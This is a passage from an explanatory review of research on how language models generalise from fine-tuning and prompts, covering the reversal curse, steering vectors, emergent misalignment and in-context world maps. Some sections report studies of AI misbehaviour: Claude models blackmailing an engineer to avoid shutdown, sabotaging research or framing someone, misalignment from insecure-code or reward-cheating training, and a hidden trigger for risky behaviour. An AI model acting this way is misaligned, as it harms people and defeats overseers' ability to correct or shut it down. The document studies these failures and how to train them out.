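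Using famous cities made the task easier for the models. When the hidden city was Ankara, fine-tuned models answered Istanbul, even when the examples included distances to nearby Turkish cities. They also had trouble telling Paris from a small city in France. Their distance predictions were much worse for known cities less than 2,000 km away, a range missing from the training data. A model that had identified Paris and calculated distances from its position should predict the distance to Brussels as well as the distance to Sydney. Treutlein and colleagues suspect that the models had difficulty producing distances shorter than any they had trained on. If so, the models could name the city without using that knowledge to predict distances outside the training range.

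The other four experiments had similarly mixed results.

| Hidden information | Each training example | Result for GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of a named function | One input and its output | Correct definitions for most simple functions, such as x + 14, but difficulty with more complex ones |
| Which two of five functions produced the data | Three inputs and outputs from one function, with no name | Poor, but better than the baseline |
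| Values of named variables, each 0 or 1 | Whether the sum of several variables is odd or even | 80% average probability for the correct value |
| Bias of a named coin | One toss | Little better than the baseline |

The coin experiment shows that a model can absorb information and still give the wrong answer. Half of the models were trained on coins with a bias of 0.7, and half on coins with a bias of 0.8. Telling these apart with 90 per cent confidence takes at least 122 tosses. Every model rated 0.8 as more likely, whichever coin it had trained on. But the models trained on 0.8 did so with more confidence, and the researchers could correctly classify 22 of the 24 GPT-3.5 models from this difference alone.

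GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks given to both. On three of them, it was no better at the training task itself, so its advantage there came from what it could do with the information afterwards.

### The reversal curse

A year earlier, Berglund, Tong and colleagues found in *The Reversal Curse* (2023) that models fail at a much simpler inference. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on one-sentence facts about invented celebrities, such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". Each fact appeared in 30 phrasings, all with the name and description in the same order.

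| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |

For facts that began with the name, the researchers also checked the probabilities the model assigned to names when given the description. The correct name was no more likely than a random one from the dataset. Larger models, other training settings and a dataset of 40,000 examples did not help. Adding other facts in both orders, from which the model might have learned that facts can be reversed, did not help either.

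The researchers found a similar gap for real people. GPT-4 could name a parent of 79 per cent of 1,000 celebrities, but when given the parent's name, it identified the child only 33 per cent of the time. This comparison is weaker evidence because the second test used only pairs for which GPT-4 had already named the parent correctly, and because many parents of celebrities appear in print far less often than their children.

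Berglund and colleagues point out that a language model learns to predict what people write, so it might have inferred the reversed fact without its outputs showing it. But people often write the same fact in both orders. A model that had learned this from pre-training should have assigned the reversed sentence a higher probability after training on the original, and these models did not.

The failure depends partly on the training objective. When a description comes before a name in the training text, a model that learns only to continue text practises predicting the name from the description, but not the reverse. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports about 80 per cent accuracy on one reversal task for GLM, a model that learns to fill gaps in a text, compared with 0 per cent for Llama. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu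 and colleagues trained models on every text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, which greatly improved performance on reversed questions.

The function experiment in *Connecting the Dots* seems to be an exception, because GPT-3.5 could find a function's input from its output after training only to find outputs from inputs. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that the model already knew from pre-training how to invert simple functions, so once it had learned that a code name meant "add 14", it could subtract 14. Pre-training does not help in this way with the link between an invented composer and an invented piece of music.

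### The same facts in the prompt

A model that cannot reverse a fact after fine-tuning can do so easily when the fact is in its prompt. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) compared fine-tuning with prompting on the same data, mainly using Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. When the prompt contained the whole set of facts about invented celebrities, the model made almost no mistakes on reversed questions. The fine-tuned model scored close to zero on a test with four options, well below chance, because it always chose names that had been answers during training.

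The researchers also built a small invented world from 110 real categories of animals and objects, along with their properties. They replaced every noun, verb and adjective with a nonsense word, so that dogs became "gruds" and mammals "abmes". The training documents might state that gruds are abmes and that abmes are "rony" (warm-blooded). The researchers then tested whether the model would conclude that gruds are rony. The wrong options were true of other things in the dataset, so a model could not succeed by recognising familiar words.

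In-context learning was again better at reversals and at combining two facts, but by a smaller margin, and fine-tuning now did better than chance on reversals. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the surrounding facts helped. If the data include the facts that birds include eagles and that eagles have wings, the word "wings" gives the model another way to link eagles back to birds. That link is an association rather than a deduction, so a correct reversal in a rich dataset is weaker evidence of logic than it looks. Neither method did well on categories for which the data gave only the larger category they belonged to.

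Fine-tuning seems to be good at accumulating evidence and poor at drawing consequences from a single statement. This could explain why it did better than prompting in *Connecting the Dots* but worse in these results. Finding a hidden city means averaging out the errors in many weak clues, and the prompts in *Connecting the Dots* held at most 200 of them. Reversing a fact takes only one clue and one step.

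Lampinen and colleagues combined prompting with fine-tuning. They put the training data in the model's prompt, had it write out rephrasings, reversals and other consequences, and added these to the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning on the enlarged dataset often did better than prompting. Fine-tuning still generalises in the same way, but the model no longer has to draw these conclusions itself because they are in its training data.

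These scores come from GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.5 Flash, which are all several generations old as of 2026. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which might help it combine separately learned facts. A model that writes out its reasoning could sometimes get round the reversal curse by listing actors and recalling the mother of each. But neither ability would show that fine-tuning a model on a fact in one order now teaches it the fact in both orders.

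### Fine-tuning as a steering direction

How can a model name a city that its training data never mentioned? Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, looked for the answer in the weights of Gemma 3, a Google model with 12 billion weights, after LoRA fine-tuning. For an input x to a layer, LoRA's correction to the output is BAx, which at the rank of 64 that they used could point in many directions. The researchers compared the corrections for 20 tokens from a training example and 20 from an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Almost all of them lay along one line, so that

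BAx ≈ c(x) · v,

where v is a fixed vector and c(x) is a number that sets its strength and sign. Adding a fixed vector to a model's activations is a common way to push its output towards some topic or attitude, and researchers call it a steering vector.

In one task, the researchers trained the model to choose the safe option in a series of scenarios, without ever labelling an option as safe. Afterwards, the model could report that it was cautious. The words most closely aligned with its steering vector included "cautious", "lowering" and a Chinese word for "reduce". The researchers then trained a single vector directly instead of using LoRA, and the resulting model identified its attitude to risk just as well.

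Wang and colleagues propose that the original model already represents caution, or Tokyo, in a form that many other parts of the network use, and that fine-tuning finds a direction that activates this representation, which then affects those other parts. On this account, the models in *Connecting the Dots* used their 25,000 examples to attach a code name to a city whose country and food they already knew, and learned no new geography. This could explain the confusion of Ankara with Istanbul, if a famous city's representation is easier to activate. It may also explain the reversal curse, since a change that takes effect at the tokens of a name has no effect when the prompt does not contain the name. Wang and colleagues did not test either explanation.

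The evidence is strongest for the attitude to risk. For cities and functions, the researchers added their directly trained vectors only at the code name, so they did not test adding the same vector to every token. On these tasks, LoRA on a single well-chosen layer produced out-of-context reasoning, but LoRA on all layers almost completely failed to. The explanation may therefore not cover ordinary fine-tuning, which changes many layers at once. Different training runs for the same function also produced quite different vectors. None of them closely resembled the obvious candidate, the difference between the model's activations for the function's real name and for its code name.

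In another task, the model had to take risks only when a trigger appeared in the prompt. Adding a single vector, always at the same position, was enough to produce this conditional behaviour. The researchers also looked for knowledge of the trigger, but neither the vector nor LoRA enabled the model to report that it had one.

### One associative process for inference and hallucination

If fine-tuning works by connecting new names to existing concepts, it may also connect unrelated things. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Generalization or Hallucination* that valid and false inferences come from the same process. They divided invented people into five groups and gave each group a city and a language. For a fifth of the people, the training data stated both, for example that Alice lives in Paris and speaks French. For the rest, it stated only the city. They then tested whether the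 model would supply the missing language for these people.

They repeated the experiment with the languages shuffled, so that Parisians might speak Japanese, and with three arbitrary pairings, such as a country and a programming language. Each score is the average rank of the expected answer among all candidates, where 0 means the model ranked it first.

| Model | City and real language | City and wrong language | Country and programming language | Profession and colour | Sport and music |
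|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 1.64 | 0.56 |
| OLMo-7B | 0.07 | 1.33 | 0.15 | 1.84 | 0.17 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 0.13 | 4.55 | 3.63 | 0.82 | 0.40 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.00 | 2.10 | 1.48 | 1.15 | 1.28 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.00 | 1.18 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.63 |

All five models learned the real pairing almost perfectly, but their results on the invented pairings varied more than Huang and colleagues' conclusion suggests. Each pairing had five possible answers, so a model that knew only that the answer was a programming language, and guessed which one, would have an average rank of 2. Qwen did worse than that on two of the invented pairings and Mistral on one. But most scores are well below 2, so the models usually extended a meaningless association to new people after seeing only a few examples.

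To explain this, the researchers analysed a network with a single attention layer. When it answers a question about a person s and a relation r (such as "speaks"), its score for a possible answer a is

score(a) = W(a, s) + W(a, r),

where W is a table of weights. Many tables fit the training data, and training tends towards one of the smallest. What counts as small depends on how the network stores the table. A transformer stores it as the product of two matrices. Training then favours a low nuclear norm, a measure of size that tends to be low when the columns of the table are copies or multiples of one another. If the network stored the table directly, training would favour a low sum of squared entries instead.

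In a simplified example, Alice and Raul both live in Paris, and the training data include the fact that Alice speaks French but not what Raul speaks. Suppose each known fact needs an entry of 1, and call the missing entry x.

| | Alice | Raul |
|---|---|---|
| Paris | 1 | 1 |
| French | 1 | x |

The sum of squares is 3 + x², which is lowest when x = 0, so a network that stores the table directly learns nothing about Raul's language. For a table of this size, the square of the nuclear norm is the sum of squares plus twice the absolute value of the determinant, or 3 + x² + 2|x − 1|. This equals 5 when x = 0 and reaches its minimum of 4 when x = 1, where Raul's column is a copy of Alice's. The transformer therefore infers that Raul speaks French.

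In the full analysis, the correct answer to every training question must beat each wrong answer by a margin of at least 1. Huang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the margin on the untrained questions is then at least

min(√(m_train / m_test), 1),

where m_train is the number of people in each group with both facts in the training data and m_test is the number with only one. If a fifth of the people have both, the margin is at least √(1/4), or 0.5. If the network stores the table directly, it gives every language the same score. The two networks can represent exactly the same functions, so, as in the earlier theory of how pre-training shapes fine-tuning, they generalise differently only because of how they store what they learn.

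The formula contains no information about causes. If we replaced "French" with "Java" in the table, the arithmetic would be the same, and the network would predict that Raul programs in Java.

This conclusion, which Huang and colleagues call a hallucination, is a reasonable guess from the training data, in which every Parisian with a known programming language uses Java. It is unreasonable only given the background knowledge that cities do not determine programming languages. Pre-training gives a large model that knowledge, but the experiments suggest that it does little to prevent such conclusions. The proof covers only a one-layer network with fixed attention, so it offers a possible explanation for the behaviour of large models but does not show that the same thing happens inside them.

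### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning on a narrow subject can also change how a model behaves in general. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure code, and the models became misaligned in areas unrelated to programming. This effect, called emergent misalignment, also appeared after training on risky financial advice and on examples of cheating a scoring system. In another experiment, a model trained on 19th-century bird names began to behave as if it were the 19th century. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (Terry, 2026) reviews these results and the hypothesis that models trained on insecure code pick up the malicious intent behind it.

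At least two rules fit the insecure-code training examples. One is to write insecure code, and the other is to behave like the kind of author who would write it. Which rule a model learns therefore depends on its inductive bias, and the models behaved as if they had learned something like the second.

Terry tested whether such effects are predictable. He fine-tuned one copy of Qwen2.5-32B to name sports teams from the American South as its favourites and another to name teams from coastal states, using just under 100 examples for each. He expected the first to become more conservative and the second more liberal, in line with the politics of those regions. He then asked each model to rate its support for nine political positions, parties and institutions on a scale from 0 to 9.

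Both fine-tuned models changed considerably, but mostly in the same way. On eight of the nine questions, the original model had put more than 95 per cent of its probability on a single number. The fine-tuned models spread theirs much more widely. Both became more favourable to gun rights, usually a conservative position, and to abortion, usually a liberal one. Both occasionally rated their support for gay marriage at 1, whereas the original model almost always answered 9.

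When Terry asked the models to explain their most extreme answers, they often contradicted themselves or wrote nonsense. The Southern model once defended a rating of 1 for gay marriage by calling marriage equality a basic human right. Terry suggests that the models may have become less coherent, in which case the new opinions are partly noise. Or they may have learned simply to express opinions, since the original model usually denied having any.

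The experiment had no control to separate these explanations from an effect of the teams. For example, a third model trained to name a favourite colour would have shown how much any training on favourites changes the answers. The two regions also overlap, because states such as Florida and South Carolina are both Southern and coastal. The result is still a useful warning about the more striking cases, such as old bird names leading to old-fashioned behaviour. That link is easy to explain afterwards, but Terry made an equally plausible prediction in advance and it was wrong.

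### Teaching a model why

Developers want a model's good behavior to generalize from its training, because they cannot list every situation it will meet. Anthropic had found that its Claude 4 models sometimes took seriously harmful actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of training this behavior out of Claude Sonnet 4 by measuring how often the model misbehaved in three kinds of test: blackmail, research sabotage, and framing someone for a crime.

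| Training data | Size in tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Good behaviour in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with ethical reasoning in the responses | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, more examples | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The most informative comparison is between the second and third rows. In both datasets, the AI always declined to do harm, in situations much like those in the test. The main difference was that the responses in the better dataset discussed why it declined. The researchers produced these responses by giving the model extra instructions about honesty, transparency or deference to people, which they removed before training.

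The advice data were less like the test, because the user faced the dilemma and the AI only gave advice, with no tools to act with. Training on them worked as well as training on 28 times as much data that resembled the test, and gave the best overall result on a separate automated audit. Training on cases like the test reduced misbehaviour on the test but not on held-out audits. Kutasov and colleagues regard this as a risk, because a developer who trains that way loses a warning sign while most of the problem remains. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on such cases, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but in very different situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on them.

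In the last step of preparing the advice data, Claude rewrote each response using the relevant part of its constitution (Anthropic's description of how Claude should behave and why). Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19 per cent, hardly better than with no training, so the subject of the conversations alone did little to reduce misbehaviour. Reasons alone may not explain the improvement either, since the rewriting could have improved the responses in several ways at once.

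In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well reduced the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories were not about blackmail. The improvement from the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning aimed at preventing harm.

Seven months later, Lindsey, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, wrote that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the earlier results because they came from selected methods and a limited set of tests.

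*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides evidence on the other side. AI agents searched for training methods against ten known problems, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents had not trained for, in audits with longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. However, all ten problems already had public benchmarks. Anthropic also cautions that such audits only approximate real-world misbehaviour and that the researchers did not check whether the gains survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

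### Principles and general tendencies

Broad transfer does not by itself show that a model has learned a principle. Training on insecure code also has broad effects, and a single steering vector can make a model more cautious about everything. General caution would reduce blackmail, sabotage and false accusations together, but it would also make the model refuse things it should do. The three tests measure only harmful actions, so a model that had only become more passive would still do well on them.

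Applying a principle requires telling cases apart as well as connecting them. Someone who understands why blackmail is wrong will judge a threat the same way whether it comes in an email or a conversation. They will also see that reporting a real safety problem to a manager is acceptable, even if the report happens to delay the AI's own shutdown. These two requirements correspond to the inductive bias probe's two scores, for respecting state and for distinguishing it. Here the "state" would be the morally relevant facts, which are much harder to write down than a board position.

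The Claude results are mixed on whether the models treat like cases alike. Good behaviour carried over from giving advice to acting with tools, which is a large change of setting. But before the new training, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, which should make no moral difference. Even Claude Opus 4.5, which had the new training, answered questions about values differently depending on whether they were about what Claude thinks or what "you" think.

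There is less evidence on whether models distinguish between different cases. Kutasov and colleagues published one example of a model's reasoning after the advice training, in which the model learns that the man in charge of wiping it is having an affair. It rejects both blackmail and gossip, considers raising legitimate concerns about the schedule, and decides to comply because the company's leaders have approved the wipe. A model applying a principle would need to make these distinctions. But models can give plausible explanations that don't match what determined their answers, so a better test would change one morally relevant fact, such as whether the leaders had approved the wipe, and check whether the decision changes too.

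## Language models given a new world in the prompt

A model can easily reverse a fact in its prompt, even though it often cannot after fine-tuning on the same fact. But a prompt may also introduce a whole system that is new to the model, such as a website. The model then has to work out the system's structure from examples and use it to answer questions. Researchers have studied this with small artificial maps, and found that a model can work out the structure and still fail to use it.

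### Words on a hidden grid

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR* (short for "in-context learning of representations"), placed 16 common words at random on a grid. One possible arrangement is:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | apple | bird | car | egg |
| Row 2 | house | milk | plane | opera |
| Row 3 | box | sand | sun | mango |
| Row 4 | rock | math | code | phone |

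They then generated a random walk, which moves at each step to a word directly above, below or beside the current one. On this grid, a walk might begin "apple, bird, milk, sand, sun". The prompt contained only the walk, and Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model with 8 billion weights, had to predict the next word. They measured its accuracy as the total probability it gave to the current word's neighbours.

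To see how the model represented the words, the researchers averaged its activations for each word over the most recent 50 steps. They then plotted these averages along the two directions of greatest variation. As the walk grew longer, the 16 points came to form the hidden grid. The same happened with words arranged in a ring and in a honeycomb.

When the prompt arranged the days of the week in a scrambled ring, the two main directions still showed the ordinary week the model had learned in pre-training. The scrambled ring appeared in the third and fourth directions. With enough context, the model nevertheless predicted the next day correctly according to the scrambled ring.

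### Dirichlet energy

Park and colleagues measured the match between activations and grid with a quantity called Dirichlet energy. It adds up the squared distances between the activations of neighbouring words, so it is low when neighbours on the grid are also close together inside the model:

E = Σᵢ Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖².

Here hᵢ is the average activation for word i, and Aᵢⱼ is 1 if words i and j are neighbours and 0 if they are not. The sum counts each pair of neighbours twice, once in each order. (Some authors halve it.)

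Three words could form a line, apple – bird – car, with each word represented by a single number. If the numbers are 0, 1 and 2, neighbouring words are 1 apart, and the energy is 2 × (1² + 1²) = 4. If bird and car swap numbers, the energy rises to 2 × (2² + 1²) = 10.

| Apple | Bird | Car | Energy | Energy divided by the total for all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 0.33 |
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 10 | 0.83 |
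| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | undefined |

The last row shows a weakness of the measure, since a model that represents every word identically has zero energy even though its representations contain no map. Later studies therefore divide the energy by the same sum taken over all pairs of words, not just neighbours.

In Llama, the energy reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to rise quickly. Park and colleagues concluded that the model first learns the structure and then uses it to make valid predictions. They also considered a simpler explanation, that the model copies neighbours from earlier in the walk. By their formula, a model that could copy perfectly after one occurrence of a word would score about 98 per cent after 100 steps on a 25-word grid. Llama's accuracy rose slowly at first and then faster, which rules out perfect copying after one occurrence but not copying that requires several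 occurrences of a pair of words.

### The case for copying

Arditi (2026) argues in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* that copying explains both the accuracy and the map. An induction circuit is a well-known mechanism in transformers. If "bird" came after "apple" earlier in the text, the circuit predicts "bird" the next time "apple" appears. Components called previous-token heads add information about the preceding word to each word's activations. Induction heads then use this information to find what followed earlier occurrences of the current word. In a random walk, any word that followed the current word before is a valid next step.

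In Arditi's replication, Llama's accuracy reached about 90 per cent after roughly 1,000 words. Deleting 32 of its 1,024 heads at random reduced accuracy only to about 85 per cent. Deleting the 32 strongest induction heads reduced it to about 40 per cent, and deleting the 32 strongest previous-token heads reduced it to about 30 per cent. The map was still present without the induction heads, but not without the previous-token heads.

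The previous-token heads could also create the map as a side effect. They add a trace of the preceding word to each word's activations, and in a random walk the preceding word is always a neighbour. Averaged over many occurrences, a word's representation becomes a mixture of itself and its neighbours. Suppose that bird is the only neighbour of both apple and car, and that apple, bird and car start as unrelated, equally distant vectors a, b and c. After one round of mixing, they become a + b, b + (a + c)/2 and c + b. Bird now lies exactly halfway between apple and car, so the three words form a line. Arditi applied the same mixing to 16 random vectors and obtained a clear grid.

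This account does not explain why the grid takes so long to appear in Llama, even though previous-token heads are active from the start. It also does not show that the map is unused. In *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?* (2026), Ransome deleted the three main directions of the map from Llama's activations. Accuracy fell from 89.4 to 69.5 per cent, while deleting three random directions had no effect. He concludes that the copying heads are responsible for most of the model's accuracy and that they work partly through the map.

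In two other studies, researchers argue that copying is only part of the explanation. Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, tested Google's Gemma 2 on a 36-word grid. Including a short walk earlier in the prompt hardly improved the model's predictions when the same walk appeared again. This is evidence against copying whole passages, but it doesn't rule out an induction circuit, which copies pairs. Stronger evidence comes from a grid where four related words stood for each position. The model could infer transitions between particular words even when the researchers had left those transitions out of the prompt, which exact copying cannot do.

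Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, mixed walks from a grid and a ring in one prompt and found both shapes in Llama's activations, in separate directions. They argue that copying would have blended the two. But averaging a word's neighbours from two unrelated maps might also leave each map in its own directions, and they did not test this. They also transplanted activations from a grid prompt into a ring prompt, which raised the probability of grid neighbours, even for pairs that never appeared in the ring prompt. But the transplanted activations came from a prompt that contained walks on the grid, so copying could also explain this result.

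Predicting the next word of a walk is therefore a poor test of whether a model has a map it can use. A better test is a question whose answer is not among the pairs in the walk.

### Inert and deployable representations

*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) calls a representation deployable in a context if it affects the model's response there. A representation is inert if an observer can read it from the activations but it has no effect on the response. It is flexibly deployable if the model can also use it in contexts other than the one that produced it. For example, someone who has learned a route through a city has a flexibly deployable map only if they can use it to find a shortcut.

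Four open models (OLMo 2 and three sizes of Gemma 3) all formed maps like Llama's when tested on grids and lines of 16 or 25 words.

The first test only delayed the prediction. In one version, the walk was part of the model's own reply, so the model continued it. In the other, the walk was in the user's message, and the model had to give the next word in its reply, after a few formatting tokens. The models did much worse in the second version than in the first, where they did well, even though the maps were equally good in both. Longer walks did not help.

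We would expect this from an induction circuit, which looks up what followed the current word. When formatting tokens come between the last word of the walk and the prediction, the current token is no longer a word on the grid.

### The "two steps down" rule

In the second test, which Lepori and colleagues call adaptive world modelling, the model must use the map for a new task. After the walk, the prompt lists pairs of words that follow an unstated rule, and the model must complete another pair. In "apple → box", "bird → sand" and "house → rock", the second word is two steps below the first on the grid above, so "plane" should give "code". The walk never moves two steps at once, so the model cannot copy the answer from it.

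All the models did poorly. Their best scores were about 40 per cent, on the four-by-four grid, for the rules of one step down and two steps down. A model could score 33 per cent on either rule without any map of the grid. For one step down, it could pick any neighbour seen in the walk. For two steps down, it could eliminate words. The grid allows only eight such pairs, with no word in more than one, and the prompt showed six of them. Those six pairs use 12 words and the question uses a 13th, so the answer must be one of the remaining three.

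When the prompt stated every word's coordinates, accuracy was usually much higher, and some models exceeded 75 per cent on the four-by-four grid. The models could infer the rule from examples and apply it to a map they were given, but not to the one they had built from the walk. When the same words appeared in the example pairs, the models' activations matched the grid less well than they had during the walk, which suggests that the models failed because their map had weakened by the time they needed it.

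Models that reason in writing before answering can write the map down, but the four that Lepori and colleagues tested still struggled. The models, all from 2025, were Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini. Some had partial success with one-step and two-step rules on lines, but their accuracy collapsed on grids. When the prompt stated the coordinates, the two Gemini models were near perfect. When asked to describe the structure behind a walk, they usually mentioned a grid of the right size, but this is much easier than placing each word on it.

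Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes did better with its reasoning switched off, though Pro did worse when limited to very short reasoning. The models did better when told the size of the grid and that the pairs mapped one position to another, but they still made some errors. All four models are now more than a year old.

### Demonstrations from other worlds

Seven months later, *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues, 2026) found that models do better when the prompt first shows the whole task completed in other worlds. Each demonstration contained a random walk, a set of example pairs, a question and its answer. The grid had the same shape every time, but the words on it changed with each demonstration and again for the final question, so the model could not reuse an earlier map.

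Demonstrations raised accuracy in all nine models tested, which came from seven model families, and on all five types of map. Most of the gain came from the first few demonstrations. Demonstrations from maps of a different shape also helped. Lepori and colleagues had tried something similar without success, but they used at most three demonstrations and kept every word in the same place.

The demonstrations did not improve the maps themselves. Matsutani and colleagues trained linear probes to place the words in a plane (or in four dimensions, for a grid that wraps around at the edges) so that neighbours were close together. They scored each probe by how well it separated pairs of neighbours from other pairs, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In a middle layer of Qwen3-4B, an Alibaba model with 4 billion weights, the score was 0.78 without demonstrations and 0.76 with 16. The Dirichlet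 energy of the walk also hardly changed.

The model did change where it stored the map. A model's activations have thousands of dimensions, and the probe finds the map in a plane within that space. The researchers compared these planes using a measure of overlap that is 1 for identical planes and 0 for perpendicular ones. In the last layer of Qwen3-4B, the planes for 0 and 16 demonstrations overlapped by only 0.19, while those for 16 and 32 overlapped by 0.88. The map therefore moved between 0 and 16 demonstrations and largely stayed in place from 16 to 32.

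Two further changes are consistent with the models using the map more. With demonstrations, the activations of words in the example pairs matched the grid better, which partly reversed the fading that Lepori and colleagues had found. The models also attended relatively more to the walk and less to the example pairs when they produced an answer.

### Deleting the map

To test whether the models relied on the map, Matsutani and colleagues deleted it. They removed the part of each word's activations that lay in the map's plane, trained a new probe to find what was left of the map, and repeated this up to 20 times. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions and matched the size of the change. The results below, for the four-by-four grid, show how much each deletion lowered the log probability of the correct answer. A drop of 0.1 means the probability fell by about 10 per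 cent.

| Model | No demonstrations: map deleted | No demonstrations: random deletion | 16 demonstrations: map deleted | 16 demonstrations: random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.117 | 0.221 | 0.106 | 0.052 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.129 | 0.124 | 0.050 | 0.023 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.023 | 0.102 | 0.026 | 0.039 |

Without demonstrations, deleting the map usually did less damage than deleting random directions, as one would expect if the model were not using the map. With 16 demonstrations, the damage from deleting the map increased relative to that from deleting random directions in all 15 combinations of model and map type, and the increase was statistically significant in 12.

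But the change came mostly from the control, random deletion, which did less damage with demonstrations in all 15 cases. Deleting the map did more damage in eight cases and less in seven. Even with 16 demonstrations, deleting the map was worse than a random deletion in only nine of the 15. Demonstrations may make a model's answers more robust to disturbance in general, but less so when the disturbance removes the map. This supports the claim that the models made some use of the map, but the effect is small, perhaps partly because the deletion was incomplete. New probes could still score about 0.7 in the later layers of Qwen3-4B afterwards.

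The evidence that moving the map makes it usable is also indirect, because the map moved and the answers improved together. A more direct test would be to shift the activations in the same way without demonstrations and measure whether accuracy rises.

### Closed models and the elimination shortcut

A model may also learn from demonstrations to eliminate words that the example pairs have already used. To check this, Matsutani and colleagues shuffled the words of the final walk, which destroys the information about the map but leaves elimination possible. The Qwen3 models did almost as well as before, so most of their improvement probably came from the elimination shortcut.

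Three closed models, OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Terra, Google's Gemini-3.8-Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Plus, gave clearer evidence of map use. The researchers minimised or switched off the models' reasoning and told them to reply with a single word. GPT-6.1-Terra exceeded 80 per cent accuracy with 32 demonstrations, and shuffling the walk clearly reduced all three models' scores.

Matsutani and colleagues also measured accuracy on only the answers that were among the three words left after elimination. A model that eliminated the other words and then guessed would be right a third of the time. With demonstrations, the models did better than that, and the closed models improved the most as the number of demonstrations grew. The researchers conclude that elimination explains much of the overall gain but not all of it.

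The deletion experiments used only open models, whose activations researchers can change, so nobody has examined the maps in the models that gave the best evidence of using one to answer. The models that provided evidence about the map's location relied mostly on a shortcut. Neither study shows how well current models do when they can reason at length.

### Puzzles, websites and Othello

Demonstrations from other worlds also helped on more familiar tasks. In the ARC-AGI puzzles, a model sees a few coloured grids before and after a transformation and must apply the same transformation to a new grid. The demonstrations were puzzles with different rules. In Mind2Web, a set of web tasks, the model had to choose the next action on a page after seeing examples from other websites. In Othello, it had to add a legal move to a list of moves without being told which game it was.

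Performance improved on all of them, but these results are weaker evidence about maps. The open models in the ARC-AGI test solved so few puzzles completely that the researchers counted correct squares instead. Copying the input grid gets 51 per cent of squares right on the first version of the benchmark and 57 per cent on the second. In Othello, a random empty square is a legal move 41 per cent of the time, so a model could gain a lot by learning only to avoid occupied squares. Matsutani and colleagues did not probe for the board or delete it in these tests.

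### What this means for prompting

A model may represent the structure of a new system but fail to apply it until the prompt demonstrates how. Adding more observations may not help, since longer walks did not improve the results of Lepori and colleagues. Complete demonstrations worked better. Accuracy fell substantially when Matsutani and colleagues removed the answers and example pairs, removed the walks, or replaced the answers with random words. If the structure is already known, stating it directly is simpler, as the test with coordinates showed.

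A failure after a single prompt is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the structure. In the prompted force test, for example, leading models were given positions and a few unexplained numbers and did not apply the law of gravity. Worked examples from other solar systems might have changed the result. Success after demonstrations also needs checking, because a model can learn a shortcut from them.

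### When transformers memorise tasks and when they infer them

Whether a transformer can handle a new system in its prompt also depends on how many different systems it was trained on. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) studied this in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* by training two-layer transformers on sequences from Markov chains. In a Markov chain, such as the random walk on a grid of words, the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state. Each chain had ten states and its own table of probabilities, and the researchers varied the number of chains in the training data.

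A network can predict such sequences in two ways. It can memorise the tables, use the prompt to recognise which chain it is seeing, and apply the stored table. Or it can estimate the probabilities by counting which states have followed the current one in the prompt. Recognising a chain takes a shorter prompt, but only counting works on a chain that was not in the training data.

| Chains in training | What the network learned |
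|---|---|
| Fewer than about 94 | To memorise the chains |
| About 94 to 7,000 | To infer new chains at first, then to memorise the training chains |
| More than about 7,000 | To infer new chains, with no later switch to memorising |

The researchers identified a separate circuit for each method. The memorising circuit condenses the prompt into a single vector that identifies the chain. When they replaced this vector with one from another chain's sequence, the network predicted according to the other chain's table. The inferring circuit is an induction circuit, the same mechanism Arditi found in Llama.

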